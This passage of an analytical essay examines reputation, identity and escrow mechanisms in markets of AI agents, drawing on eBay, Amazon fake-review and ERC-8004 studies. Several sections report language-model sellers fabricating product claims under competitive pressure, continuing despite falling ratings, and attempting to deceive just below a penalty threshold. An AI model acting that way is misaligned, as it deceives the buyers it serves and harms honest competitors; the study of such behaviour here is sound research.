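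Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. One explanation is that a seller who already has a negative rating has less reputation to protect and takes less care. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with lower reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negative ratings than usual just before leaving. Sellers who planned to leave may have cheated more beforehand, although bad ratings could also have driven some of them out.

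Ratings may do more to improve sellers' conduct than to remove bad sellers. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers, which made it safer for buyers to complain. Tadelis describes a study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl of about 15,000 users before and after the change. Buyers became more satisfied, but sellers left no faster than before. In the baseball card experiment, sellers with better ratings were less likely to send a counterfeit or nothing at all, but the genuine cards they sent were no better than those from other sellers.

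### Scores that hardly vary

A rating can guide buyers only if good and bad sellers have different scores. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis examined almost two million eBay sellers and more than 15 million transactions between 2011 and 2014. The average seller had 99.3% positive ratings and the median seller had 100%. Bad sellers were still on the site, because buyers sent three times as many complaints to customer service as they left negative ratings.

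Many unhappy buyers said nothing in public. Under eBay's older rules, a seller who received a negative rating from a buyer usually retaliated with one within a day. In an Airbnb experiment, guests who reviewed only because they were offered a coupon reported worse stays than other reviewers, which suggests that disappointed guests were otherwise more likely to keep quiet.

Nosko and Tadelis therefore counted missing ratings against the seller, by dividing positive ratings by all transactions instead of by the number of ratings. If two sellers each had 100 sales and no negative ratings, but one had 90 positive ratings and the other had 50, both would score 100% on eBay's measure, but they would score 90% and 50% on the new one. The average score fell to 64% on the new measure, and sellers' scores varied much more. When eBay moved sellers with higher scores up the search results for a random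 group of buyers, those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again.

Buying agents could supply much of the feedback that human buyers don't give. An agent can report on every purchase with almost no effort, and it has less reason than a person to fear an angry seller. But selling agents can produce praise just as easily.

### Buying five stars

People already sell favourable reviews in large numbers. For *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) had research assistants monitor private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. On an average day in 2020, they found about 23 such groups, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product, typically waited some days, posted a five-star review and received a full refund. For about 15% of products, the seller also paid the recruit, an average of $6.24. Because the recruit had bought the product,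 Amazon labelled the review a verified purchase.

The researchers tracked about 1,500 products that sought such reviews. Average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews roughly doubled. Amazon deleted about half of these products' reviews, but took more than 100 days on average. By then the seller had already made the extra sales.

Sellers who had recruited reviewers just before a wave of review deletions in March 2020 served as a comparison group, since they got little for their money. In *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, a shorter account of the work, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio estimate that bought reviews improved a product's sales rank by about 16%. After sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell from 4.4 to 4.1 stars within eight weeks and one-star reviews became more common. New products followed the same pattern, which is evidence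 against the theory that good sellers buy reviews to get started.

The costs also favour bad sellers. Since the seller refunds the reviewer's purchase, a fake review mainly costs the seller what the product cost to make, plus fees. Sherry He and colleagues compare two $25 products. The one that costs $15 to make needs about 2.4 extra sales to pay for a fake review, while the one that costs $20 needs about 8.1.

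The gap is far wider in the two-quality market. Ignoring fees, a fake review costs the seller of a bad item 100, and that seller earns 740 on one real sale, enough to pay for seven fake reviews. A fake review costs the seller of a good item 800, and that seller earns only 40 a sale, so it takes 20 extra sales to pay for one. Bought reviews are therefore the opposite of a useful signal, because sellers of bad items can afford them more easily than sellers of good ones.

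### Sellers that fabricate under pressure

Selling agents may give buyers many reasons to complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* describes a simulated market in which language models wrote listings for products from real catalogues. Each seller saw some of its product's true attributes and could add further claims. The researchers counted an added claim as fabricated if the product's full record didn't support it. When sellers were told to list only genuine attributes but were also pressured to beat competitors, fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80%.

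Those rates partly reflect conflicting instructions. In one version of the competitive pressure, sellers were told that their only objective was to beat competitors on attractiveness, and in another they were told to "ignore generic disclaimers." The four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, are also old. The newer sellers in the *Toolflation* markets exaggerated mostly in mild ways.

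Rewording the instruction helped little. Polite requests, strict orders, ethical appeals and checklists all left fabrication high. The most effective wording was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a lower rating. This warning reduced fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash under one kind of pressure. It had little effect on the other two models.

When the researchers showed buying agents an honest listing and one for the same product with invented features, the agents chose the one with invented features at least 80% of the time, and often almost always. The agents had no ratings to consult and no way to test the claims.

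### A penalty based on complaints

The platform in this market sees only the complaint rate *D*, the share of a seller's buyers who complain, and never learns which claims are true. Some misled buyers say nothing, and some satisfied buyers complain by mistake.

The simplest response is to lower a seller's rating in proportion to *D*. But honest sellers get mistaken complaints too, so any flat penalty strong enough to deter liars also harms them. The researchers propose a different formula, which they call CARP:

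penalty = *c*(1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Under the last part, a seller loses nothing for complaints up to a tolerance τ, which the researchers set at about 0.075, or one and a half times the rate of mistaken complaints. The number *c* sets the overall strength.

The middle part makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good rating *r*, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears to the seller as zero to five stars. With λ at about 3.6, the penalty for each complaint above the tolerance is 4.6 times as large for a five-star seller as for a seller with no stars. The penalty rises with the rating because buyers check a trusted seller's claims less carefully. In the model, a buyer misled by a five-star seller is only 1/4.6 times as likely to complain as one misled by a seller with no stars. Without the heavier penalty, the most trusted sellers, who also reach the most buyers, would be penalized least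 for lying.

Suppose two sellers start a round with four stars, so *r* is 0.8. One is honest and the other misleads 60% of its buyers. Of the satisfied buyers, 5% complain by mistake. For illustration, let 24% of misled buyers complain, set *c* to 1, and let each seller recover a fifth of the distance to a perfect rating every round.

| | Honest seller | Lying seller |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from misled buyers | 0 | 0.24 × 0.60 = 0.144 |
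| Mistaken complaints | 0.05 × 1 = 0.050 | 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.020 |
| Complaint rate *D* | 0.050 | 0.164 |
| Excess over 0.075 | 0 | 0.089 |
| Penalty | 0 | 3.88 × 0.089 = 0.345 |
| Recovery | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| New rating | 0.840 (4.2 stars) | 0.495 (2.5 stars) |

A flat penalty that punished the liar just as severely would deduct about 0.105 from the honest seller's rating every round. That rating would fall until it settled at about 2.4 stars, although the seller had never misled anyone.

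In the simulations, 30 sellers competed for five rounds. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, 91% under a strong flat penalty and 96% under three established rating methods. When CARP was run without its tolerance, they kept 89%. With all four models, CARP also did best on the researchers' combined measure of harm to buyers and honest sellers.

To set the tolerance, the platform has to estimate how many complaints an honest seller gets. It bases the estimate on the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works as long as nearly honest sellers are the largest group. The two-quality market would lose its good sellers well before nearly honest sellers stopped being the largest group, so the estimate should stay reliable for as long as good sellers remain. But an operator who opened hundreds of accounts overnight could make deceptive sellers the largest group and raise the tolerance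 for everyone, unless the platform noticed and changed its method.

### The note that changed the sellers' behaviour

A lower rating protects buyers by sending them elsewhere, but the penalty alone did little to change the sellers' behavior, and they kept fabricating as their ratings and sales fell. Fabrication dropped only when the researchers added a reflection step called SPARC, a short note in the seller's prompt after its rating has fallen. In the note, they tell the seller that "whatever you CHANGED in your last listing is hurting you" and instruct it to reverse the change.

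Without memory, sellers removed their false claims, recovered their rating and then started fabricating again. When a second version of the note stayed in the prompt permanently, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two models that had fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. A neutral note that appeared at the same moments had almost no effect.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* interprets this as self-interest, since sellers lied when there was no penalty and stopped when lying reduced their sales. The experiment doesn't establish that, because no group received the SPARC note without the penalty. The sellers may have been obeying an instruction to undo their last change.

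The platform also doesn't normally write a seller's prompt. An operator who wants lasting sales has good reason to add such a note, because its agent otherwise loses customers without working out why, but an operator who plans to abandon the account soon has none. SPARC could therefore help honest businesses control clumsy agents, but it offers little protection against deliberate deceivers. The comparison between CARP and other penalties has the same weakness, because every seller in it used SPARC.

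### Deception that draws no complaints

A careful seller could keep its deception just below the tolerance. With the numbers from the worked round, a four-star seller could mislead about 13% of its buyers in every round without penalty. When the researchers told language models to try this, the models exceeded the limit, fabricating 47% to 77% of their added claims, and lost their ratings. A more capable model might do better, and so might a short program that tracks the rating and adjusts the number of false claims.

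A seller who deceives buyers about credence goods need not be careful. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* describes its product attributes as credence properties, but its penalty works only if misled buyers notice and complain. A buyer will find out in the first heavy rain that a jacket isn't waterproof, but may never find out that its cotton isn't organic. If no more than 7.5% of misled buyers complain, a seller can mislead every buyer and stay within the tolerance.

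Heavier penalties can't solve this, because any penalty multiplied by an excess of zero is still zero. The platform would need some other source of evidence, such as an occasional audit by someone able to judge the work.

### When agents write the ratings

Fake reviews written by humans leave traces because each reviewer needs an Amazon account and a purchase history. Researchers who studied the Facebook groups told Nautilus that products with bought reviews have to rely on a fairly small number of reviewers, so those products can be identified with high accuracy from the network of products and reviewers.

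An operator with many buying agents can review itself. Even if the platform accepts ratings only after a purchase, the operator pays itself and loses only the platform's fee. At a price of 840 and a fee of 8%, a five-star rating for a worthless digital file costs about 67. One sale of a bad item to a real buyer, which earns about 673 after the fee, would pay for ten such ratings. The operator could also spread its ratings over so many accounts that no small group stands out.

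Fake complaints might also become more common. He et al. considered attacks on competitors unlikely on Amazon, because the attacker must pay full price for the rival's product and shares the benefit with every other competitor. An agent that can get a refund pays much less. CARP would make honest, highly rated sellers attractive targets, since its penalty is heaviest for them. In the worked example, if ten of an honest four-star seller's 100 buyers were hostile agents that all complained, the seller's rating would fall to about 2.8 stars in one round.

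Early data from real agents are somewhat concerning. ERC-8004 is a standard for listing AI agents on public blockchains and recording feedback about them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) counted 122,798 feedback records from 3,073 reviewers on one blockchain, Base. On another, BSC, only 76 reviewers supplied more than 29,000 records. They averaged 387 records each but rated only about 57 agents each, so they must often have rated the same agent several times. A record that depends on 76 accounts would be easy to distort, though the repeated ratings may be honest automated monitoring.

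On Ethereum, the average rated agent had only two pieces of feedback, and scores clustered at 100, as they did on eBay. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* also found no significant correlation between the scores that the same agent received on different blockchains. If the scores measured quality well, they should have agreed at least roughly.

Honest raters can also be poor judges. In Wang and colleagues' simulated market, buying agents approved purchases of items that the seller didn't have. An agent that can't tell whether it received what it paid for will give a bad seller a good rating. If many buyers use the same model, they will all make the same mistake.

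### Buyers who ignore ratings

A bad rating reduces a seller's sales only if buyers act on it. In the CARP simulations, a formula cut sales when the seller's rating fell. The language models that chose between honest and padded listings were not given ratings, so the study doesn't show whether real buying agents would avoid a low-rated seller with an attractive description.

The price-driven customers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market gave sellers little reason to protect their ratings. The Magentic Marketplace agents that accepted the first proposal would have the same effect. A principal could partly fix this with a firm rule, such as refusing any seller rated below four stars. But if good and bad sellers all have scores close to 100%, that rule excludes almost nobody.

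Platforms can rank sellers by their ratings, so that ratings affect sales even when buyers don't read them. The eBay buyers in Nosko and Tadelis's experiment never saw the new score, but it changed which sellers appeared first. Ranking could be more effective still with agents that contact only a few sellers or fall back on list order. Ranking by ratings also increases the reward for faking them, because fake ratings then influence buyers who never look at ratings. On Amazon, products whose sellers recruited fake reviewers moved up the search results and kept their better positions for several weeks.

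## Identity and the cost of starting again

A bad rating belongs to an account, and the operator can open another, as the deceiver in Agent Bazaar did. A seller who can do this never has to accept a worse standing than a newcomer's, so the most it can lose by cheating is the difference between how buyers treat an established seller and how they treat a new one. If buyers trust newcomers, that difference is small and ratings deter very little cheating.

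### Why newcomers have to pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyzed how free name changes affect a community of strangers. In each round of their game, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to deal honestly or cheat. Two honest players gain 1 each. A cheat gains 2 from an honest partner, who loses 1, and two cheats gain nothing. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see every name's full history, but a player can take a new name for free, and nobody can then tell that player from a real newcomer.

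If names were permanent, a simple rule would keep almost everyone honest. Players would deal honestly with newcomers and cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheated would gain 1 but lose 2 in the next round. If players could change names freely, a player could cheat, take a new name and be treated honestly as a newcomer.

The players could instead agree to all stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. That removes the gain from cheating even when new names are free, but a single malicious player or mistyped command ends cooperation for everyone. In a large population, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round.

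Under a sturdier rule, established players exploit newcomers. The newcomer deals honestly while the established partner cheats, just often enough that nobody would choose to take a new name and go through it again. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to do this in about 58% of rounds. Friedman and Resnick call it paying dues. If a share α of the players leaves each round, the community loses α/(2 − α) of its possible gains, which is 5.3% when α is a tenth and 14.3% when it is a quarter. They proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement does substantially better. Established players can't spare genuine newcomers without also sparing cheats who have changed their names.

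Newcomers to real markets face dues of various kinds. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, as the postcard dealer's new accounts did. When strangers trade cards for the game Magic online, the one without a reputation has to send first. A low price at least transfers money from the newcomer to the buyer, whereas tedious registration takes up the newcomer's time and benefits nobody.

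The losses in this game are modest because cheating an honest partner gains only 1 more than dealing honestly, and an honest deal itself gains 1. In the two-quality market at a price of 840, a bad item earns its seller 700 more than a good one, or 17.5 times the honest profit of 40, so the dues there would have to be much larger.

### What a new identity would have to cost

Identity rules raise *F*, the cost to a deceiver of a fresh identity. With the earlier figures, a deceiver makes ten sales before the platform closes the account, each with a cost of 100 and an expected penalty of 100. At price *p*, the deceiver therefore earns 10 × (*p* − 200) − *F* from each identity. Deceivers keep entering, and the price keeps falling, until this profit reaches zero at a price of 200 + *F*/10. Good sellers stay only if the price is at least 800, so *F* must be at least 6,000, compared with the 50 assumed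 in the earlier example.

An honest newcomer has to pay the same fee.

| Entry fee | Bad items per 100 when deceivers stop entering | Price | Honest profit per sale | Honest sales needed to recover the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 25 | 800 | 0 | never recovered |
| 6,500 | about 19 | 850 | 50 | 130 |
| 7,000 | 12.5 | 900 | 100 | 70 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 | 40 |

At a fee of 6,000, existing good sellers have no reason to leave, but no honest newcomer would join. Honest newcomers are better off with a higher fee, up to 8,000, because it keeps out more deceivers and so raises the price. Even then, someone who expects to sell ten items will stay away. The fee mostly excludes small and occasional sellers, including many who would have been honest.

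The fee could be much lower if deceivers were stopped after fewer sales. If ratings ended a deceptive account after two sales on average, a fee of 1,600 would keep every deceiver out, and an honest newcomer would recover it in eight sales. If a deceiver could make 100 sales before being stopped, the fee would have to be 80,000, which an honest newcomer would need 400 sales to recover. Quick, reliable ratings and costly identities therefore work far better together than either does alone.

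A single fee also affects rich and poor operators differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee has to exceed 100 to stop a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1, but a fee that high would exclude poor players, who can expect to gain only about 10 from the whole game.

### One operator, many names

A platform might be able to avoid fees if it could test whether its accounts belong to different parties. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is practically impossible in a large network unless a central authority vouches for identities. The only direct way for two accounts to prove they are separate is to do something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles within the same minute.

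Tests that check whether each account has its own computing power work badly when participants have unequal resources. The test must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an operator with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants. The platform would also have to test every account at the same moment, because otherwise one machine could pass for any number of accounts in turn. A market that admits new sellers every day would therefore have to keep retesting everybody at once. A market for AI agents also can't use puzzles designed to keep software out, since its intended users are software.

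Existing members could vouch for new ones, but Douceur showed that this also fails if the platform only counts how many members vouch. If a new account needs five members to vouch for it, an operator who gets five accounts accepted can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes.

### How ERC-8004 works

ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for listing agents, is the largest live test of what happens when anyone can create an agent identity. It started on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on two cheaper blockchains, BSC and Base, a few days later. It has three registries, or public lists:

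1. The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token. The token links to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services. Anyone can register by paying the blockchain's transaction fee, and the owner can sell the token.
2. The reputation registry records feedback. A client posts a number, can add labels such as "uptime", and can link to evidence such as a payment record. The client can later withdraw the rating but can't erase it.
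3. The validation registry is for independent checks. An agent asks a validator to examine a piece of work, perhaps by running the job again, and the validator posts a verdict. By mid-May 2026, nobody had put this registry into operation on any of the three blockchains.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), an Ethereum standard, required an agent to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This made it harder for strangers to post false complaints, but an agent could still authorise its own fake clients. A later draft kept the requirement and acknowledged that "Sybil attacks are still possible, inflating the reputation of fake agents." It left the problem to outside services that would judge the reviewers.

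The version in use no longer requires the authorisation. It rejects ratings from an agent's owner and approved operators, but the owner can get around that by sending a little money to a new wallet (a blockchain account) and rating from there. Software that retrieves an average score from the registry has to specify whose ratings to include, because an unfiltered average is easy to fake. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found that the services meant to identify trustworthy reviewers do not yet exist.

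### What the registries contained

That study collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. It flagged reviewers as coordinated Sybils if the first money in their wallets came from a common source, then removed those reviewers' ratings to see what remained.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
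| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 of the 173,000 registrations, or 7%, had a valid file that listed a service. This count is based on what the files list, so the share with a working service could be lower. Many of the rest look like placeholders rather than frauds. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no file, and operators had registered nearly half in batches.

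A shared source of money is imperfect evidence of coordination. The researchers ignored smart contracts when looking for shared sources, but cryptocurrency exchanges often pay customers from ordinary wallets. Strangers who bought their first coins at the same exchange could therefore look like one group, which would make the flagged shares too high.

Some groups of reviewers are hard to explain that way. On the Base blockchain, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those wallets never did anything again. On BSC, a single source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three quarters of that blockchain's total.

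Coordinated reviewers may not all have been trying to inflate scores. Where an agent had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 on BSC. Some of these reviewers may be automated monitoring services or rivals, but a buyer can't treat their ratings as independent opinions.

Few ratings are visibly connected to a purchase. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of payment that agents there normally use, to the agent they rated or anyone else.

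Faking a score costs almost nothing. The median fee for posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BSC and 0.27 cents on Base, and one perfect rating was enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90. A single rating can also ruin an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

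Little money depended on these scores. Among agents on Base with traceable payments, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. The registries therefore show how cheaply someone can manufacture a reputation when identities are nearly free. They don't yet show deceivers driving out good sellers, because there was hardly any market.

*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by the pseudonymous OB-David, covers only Ethereum, up to June 9, 2026. It found that 95.19% of registered agents had no clients, close to the other study's count of agents without ratings. Both used the same public data, so the match mainly confirms the counting. OB-David also found that agents rarely rated other agents and that most feedback came from ordinary wallets. Actual activity is probably higher, because much of what agents do isn't recorded on a blockchain, and Ethereum's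 fees discourage people from recording it there.

### Selling a good name

A deceiver can also buy an established identity instead of building one. An ERC-8004 token keeps its ratings when its owner sells it, so the buyer inherits trust that someone else earned. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed addition to the standard, would link an agent's identities on different blockchains to one non-transferable token. Penalties would stay with that token even if the owner unlinked it from the blockchain where the cheating happened. But an owner could still sell the wallet's private key, and a cheat could start again with a new wallet.

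TAP would also score newcomers lower than agents with longer records. An agent with one perfect rating on one blockchain would score 4,000 out of 10,000, and an agent with 1,024 perfect ratings would score 7,500. Faking the extra 1,023 ratings would cost about $2.76 at Base's median fee, and the fakes would raise the agent's score unless the people who report ratings to TAP filtered them out.

A seller who plans to quit normally has nothing left to protect, but being able to sell a good name gives them a reason to stay honest until the end. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis that makes this argument, and an earlier model of his in which good sellers' names can pass to less skilled sellers. Buyers need to know when a name has changed hands, which they can see if it is sold publicly as a token but not if the seller privately sells the key.

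### Deposits

An operator could put up a deposit for each identity and get it back on leaving, unless somebody proves that the agent cheated. A deceiver who forfeits a deposit of 8,000 with each closed account loses as much as one who pays a fee of 8,000 for each identity. An honest newcomer gives up only the use of the money. At 10% interest, that costs 800 a year, which is the profit on four sales at 200 each. Recovering the fee would take 40 sales.

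Those figures hold only if the platform judges complaints correctly. If one false complaint succeeded for every 500 honest sales, a deposit of 8,000 would cost honest sellers another 16 per sale. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees to deposits because someone with authority has to decide when a deposit is lost.

The platform also has to hold the deposit until buyers have had time to discover any fraud. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a builder describes a registry that combines a deposit with a waiting period before withdrawal. A wait of a few weeks may be enough for software that soon breaks, but a buyer of credence goods may never discover the fraud.

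Deposits don't require names, so sellers give up little privacy, but sellers without capital are kept out. Deposits also discourage cheating fairly well when somebody sells or rents out an identity, because the new user's cheating still puts the deposit at risk. The owner would want at least 8,000 from a renter likely to cheat. An operator can reuse computing power from one test to the next, but can't use the same money to back two accounts at once.

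### Verified legal owners

"Know your agent" schemes, named after banks' "know your customer" checks, tie each agent to a verified person or company. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, argues for them in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He wants every agent to carry proof of who deployed it, what its principal has allowed it to do, and which person can withdraw that permission. Payment companies are developing similar credentials.

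Shikiar's main concern is that a merchant or bank can't tell an authorised purchase from one by a hijacked agent. Verification would help with that, but it doesn't show that a seller's goods are good. It helps against lemons mostly through *S*, the penalty for proven deception, which affects only operators who can be found. In the worked case, a penalty of 9,000 would keep out all deceivers without an entry fee, even if only one cheated buyer in ten could prove the deception. Honest sellers would pay nothing unless they were wrongly convicted.

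The penalty has to be collectable, though. A company with no assets can pass an identity check, cheat and go bankrupt, and a court may be unable to reach an owner abroad. An operator could also pay somebody poor to appear as the legal owner, so verifying identity without checking assets might raise *F* only by that person's fee.

Schemes that verify a seller's legal identity keep out people without recognised documents and sellers from countries that the verifier doesn't serve. They also reduce privacy the most, because the verifier, or anyone who steals its records, can connect an agent's dealings to a real name.

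### One credential per person

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way to limit people to one name each without revealing who they are. An intermediary that knows people's real identities would certify one permanent pseudonym per person for each market. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to using an envelope lined with carbon paper. The applicant writes a pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter. This certifies the pseudonym without the intermediary seeing it. Cryptography can do the same with electronic messages.

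If each person could get only one identity certificate, other traders would distrust anyone without one, so a cheat who lost theirs could not start again on equal terms. An honest newcomer would pay almost nothing and would not need to pay dues. In an agent marketplace, one person may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents, so all of them would have to share one record. Companies would need a separate rule, because one person can set up many of them.

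The scheme keeps out people who can't prove to the intermediary who they are. Annual events could instead give one anonymous token to everyone who turns up in person, which would remove the need for documents but exclude people who can't attend. The scheme protects privacy well but not perfectly. If a new pseudonym appears just after the intermediary certifies someone, the intermediary can guess whose it is.

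The main weakness is that people can rent out their identities. Friedman and Resnick expected most people to be very reluctant to lend their real identity, but many Amazon customers posted fake reviews from their own accounts in exchange for just a free product. A ban from an agent marketplace does little harm to someone who never plans to sell there. If such people rent out their credentials for 50, *F* is 50, far below the 8,000 needed in the worked case.

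A credential that covered many markets would be more expensive to rent than a narrow one, because its owner would risk exclusion from all of them. But it would let observers connect everything the owner does under it. Friedman and Resnick give the example of someone in an Alcoholics Anonymous support group who doesn't want comments there linked to comments elsewhere.

### Trust inherited from trusted peers

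*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents a scoring method for file-sharing networks, where some members pass off fake files as real. Each member divides its trust among those who have sent it good files. A member's score is the trust it receives from others, and trust from high-scoring members counts for more. The algorithm repeats the calculation until the scores settle. It also reserves some trust for a few members the network's designers chose in advance.

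Suppose the reserved share is 20% and goes to agent A. A gives 90% of its trust to B and, after one good deal with X, the other 10% to X. B gives all of its trust to A. X belongs to a deceiver whose accounts trust only one another. The scores settle at 47% for A, 34% for B and 19% for the deceiver's accounts combined. If the deceiver adds a thousand more accounts, the combined score of all its accounts is still 19%. If A had never dealt with X, that score would be zero.

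EigenTrust avoids the weakness that Douceur found in counting vouchers, because a deceiver's extra accounts only divide the trust that reaches their group. But this protection depends on reserving a share of trust for members chosen in advance. Without that share, trust would keep flowing into the deceiver's group and never leave, until the group held all of it. The chosen members therefore serve much the same purpose as the central authority that Douceur thought necessary.

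In simulations, Kamvar and colleagues found that the method significantly reduced the number of fake files on the network under a variety of conditions. Unlike file-sharers, who can usually tell when a file is fake, buyers of credence goods can't judge the quality of what they receive, so they would unknowingly pass trust on to bad sellers.

EigenTrust keeps out honest newcomers who have never dealt with anyone the network trusts, unless the platform sets aside some orders for unknown sellers. It doesn't require real names, but somebody has to record who dealt with whom, and those records may reveal a business's suppliers and customers. A deceiver can buy a trusted account or pay its owner for an endorsement. In the example, a tenth of A's trust gave the deceiver almost a fifth of the total.

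A draft Ethereum standard, ERC-8107, would let agents publish endorsements of one another and later withdraw them. An agent could also refuse to rely on another agent, even if others had endorsed it. That would limit the damage from a bought endorsement once somebody noticed it, but the first buyers to trust it would already have paid.

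## Escrow, refunds and staked claims

Ratings and identity rules threaten a seller's future sales, so they have little hold on a seller who plans to leave. A platform can also put money at risk in the sale itself. There are three main ways to do this:

- With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's payment and passes it to the seller once the goods arrive.
- With a refund guarantee, the platform promises to repay a buyer who receives nothing, or something much worse than the listing described.
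- With a warrant, the seller stakes its own money on a specific claim, such as "this dataset was last updated in November", and loses the stake if somebody shows that the claim is false.

Escrow, refunds and staked claims all raise *kS*, the deceiver's expected penalty per sale. Escrow mainly raises *k* for sellers who deliver nothing, because the seller has to show a delivery before getting paid, instead of the buyer having to get the money back afterwards. A refund guarantee raises *k* by giving cheated buyers a reason to complain, but it raises *S* only if the platform recovers the refund from the seller. Even then the penalty is weak, because a deceiver who only has to return the price still profits unless most cheated buyers prove their case. A warrant can make *S* much larger than the price.

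Escrow addresses moral hazard, because the seller can't take the money without delivering. It does little about adverse selection, since the owner of a lemon can still deliver it and get paid. A refund guarantee helps with both problems if buyers can prove that the goods were worse than described. Of the three, a warrant deals most directly with adverse selection, because buyers see it before they choose. It can serve as the badge of quality that the two-quality market lacked, because it costs bad sellers much more than honest ones, who get their stake back.

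### Alipay, eBay and Eachnet

The Chinese shopping site Taobao opened in 2003, when few of its potential customers had credit cards. Its owner, Alibaba, created the payment service Alipay a year later. As O'Reilly's *The Chinese e-Merging Market* explains, Alipay held each payment in escrow until the shopper received the order, while PayPal passed the money to the merchant at once. Taobao had 925 million active users by 2021, according to *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market* (Lin, 2025). Escrow alone doesn't explain this growth, because Taobao also checks sellers' real names, takes deposits from new shops and closes shops that break its rules.

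*Reputation and Regulations* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2016) estimates that eBay's refund guarantee raised total welfare by 2.9% when it was added to a site that already had reputation badges. Sellers' quality improved, which reduced moral hazard, and low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, which reduced adverse selection. Sellers with a badge lost part of their price premium, presumably because the guarantee made it safer to buy from anyone else. That should help honest newcomers, but it also weakens the reward for building a good record. eBay was in no danger of collapse at the time, so this modest gain is a poor guide to what a guarantee could do for a market close to losing its good sellers.

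A guarantee can also backfire. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013) argue in *More Trusting, Less Trust?* that protected buyers trust sellers more readily, which attracts dishonest sellers and may lead them to cheat more often. In data from the early years of Eachnet, a Chinese site similar to eBay, they found that stronger protection led to less favourable ratings.

Whether a guarantee helps probably depends on who pays for it. If the platform in the two-quality market fully compensates every cheated buyer from its own funds, buyers can ignore the share of bad items and will pay up to 1,000 for anything described as good. A deceiver then makes 900 per sale instead of 740 and faces no larger penalty. If the platform takes the refund from the seller instead, the deceiver loses 1,000 each time a buyer proves the deception. To do this, the platform must be able to find the seller or already hold the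 money.

### When the operator takes the deposits

Darknet markets, websites that sell mostly illegal drugs and hide their users' identities, used escrow in conditions closer to those of an anonymous agent marketplace. A cheated buyer couldn't sue or go to the police, and a seller could come back under a new name. Silk Road, which opened in 2011, combined ratings with escrow. Buyers paid in bitcoin, and the site held the money until they confirmed delivery. Trade continued until the FBI closed the site in October 2013, and other markets soon copied its system of ratings and escrow.

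Escrow protected buyers from sellers but left both exposed to theft by the operator. In March 2015, the people running Evolution, then one of the largest darknet markets, shut the site and disappeared with its users' deposits, which press reports valued at about $12 million.

An operator has a reason to steal the money in escrow when it exceeds the commission the operator still expects to earn. If a market charges 4% and holds each payment for ten days, the deposits equal its income over 250 days. An operator who expects the police to close the market sooner than that would make more by stealing the deposits. Holding payments for longer gives buyers more time to find faults, but it also makes theft more attractive. A legal platform with a valuable business and a known owner has much more to lose by stealing.

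Some darknet markets held payments in bitcoin addresses that required signatures from any two of the buyer, the seller and the market. The market could settle a dispute by signing with one side but couldn't take the money alone. AI agents could use the same arrangement through software contracts on a blockchain. However, a market operator who secretly runs the seller's account controls two of the three signatures and can take the money.

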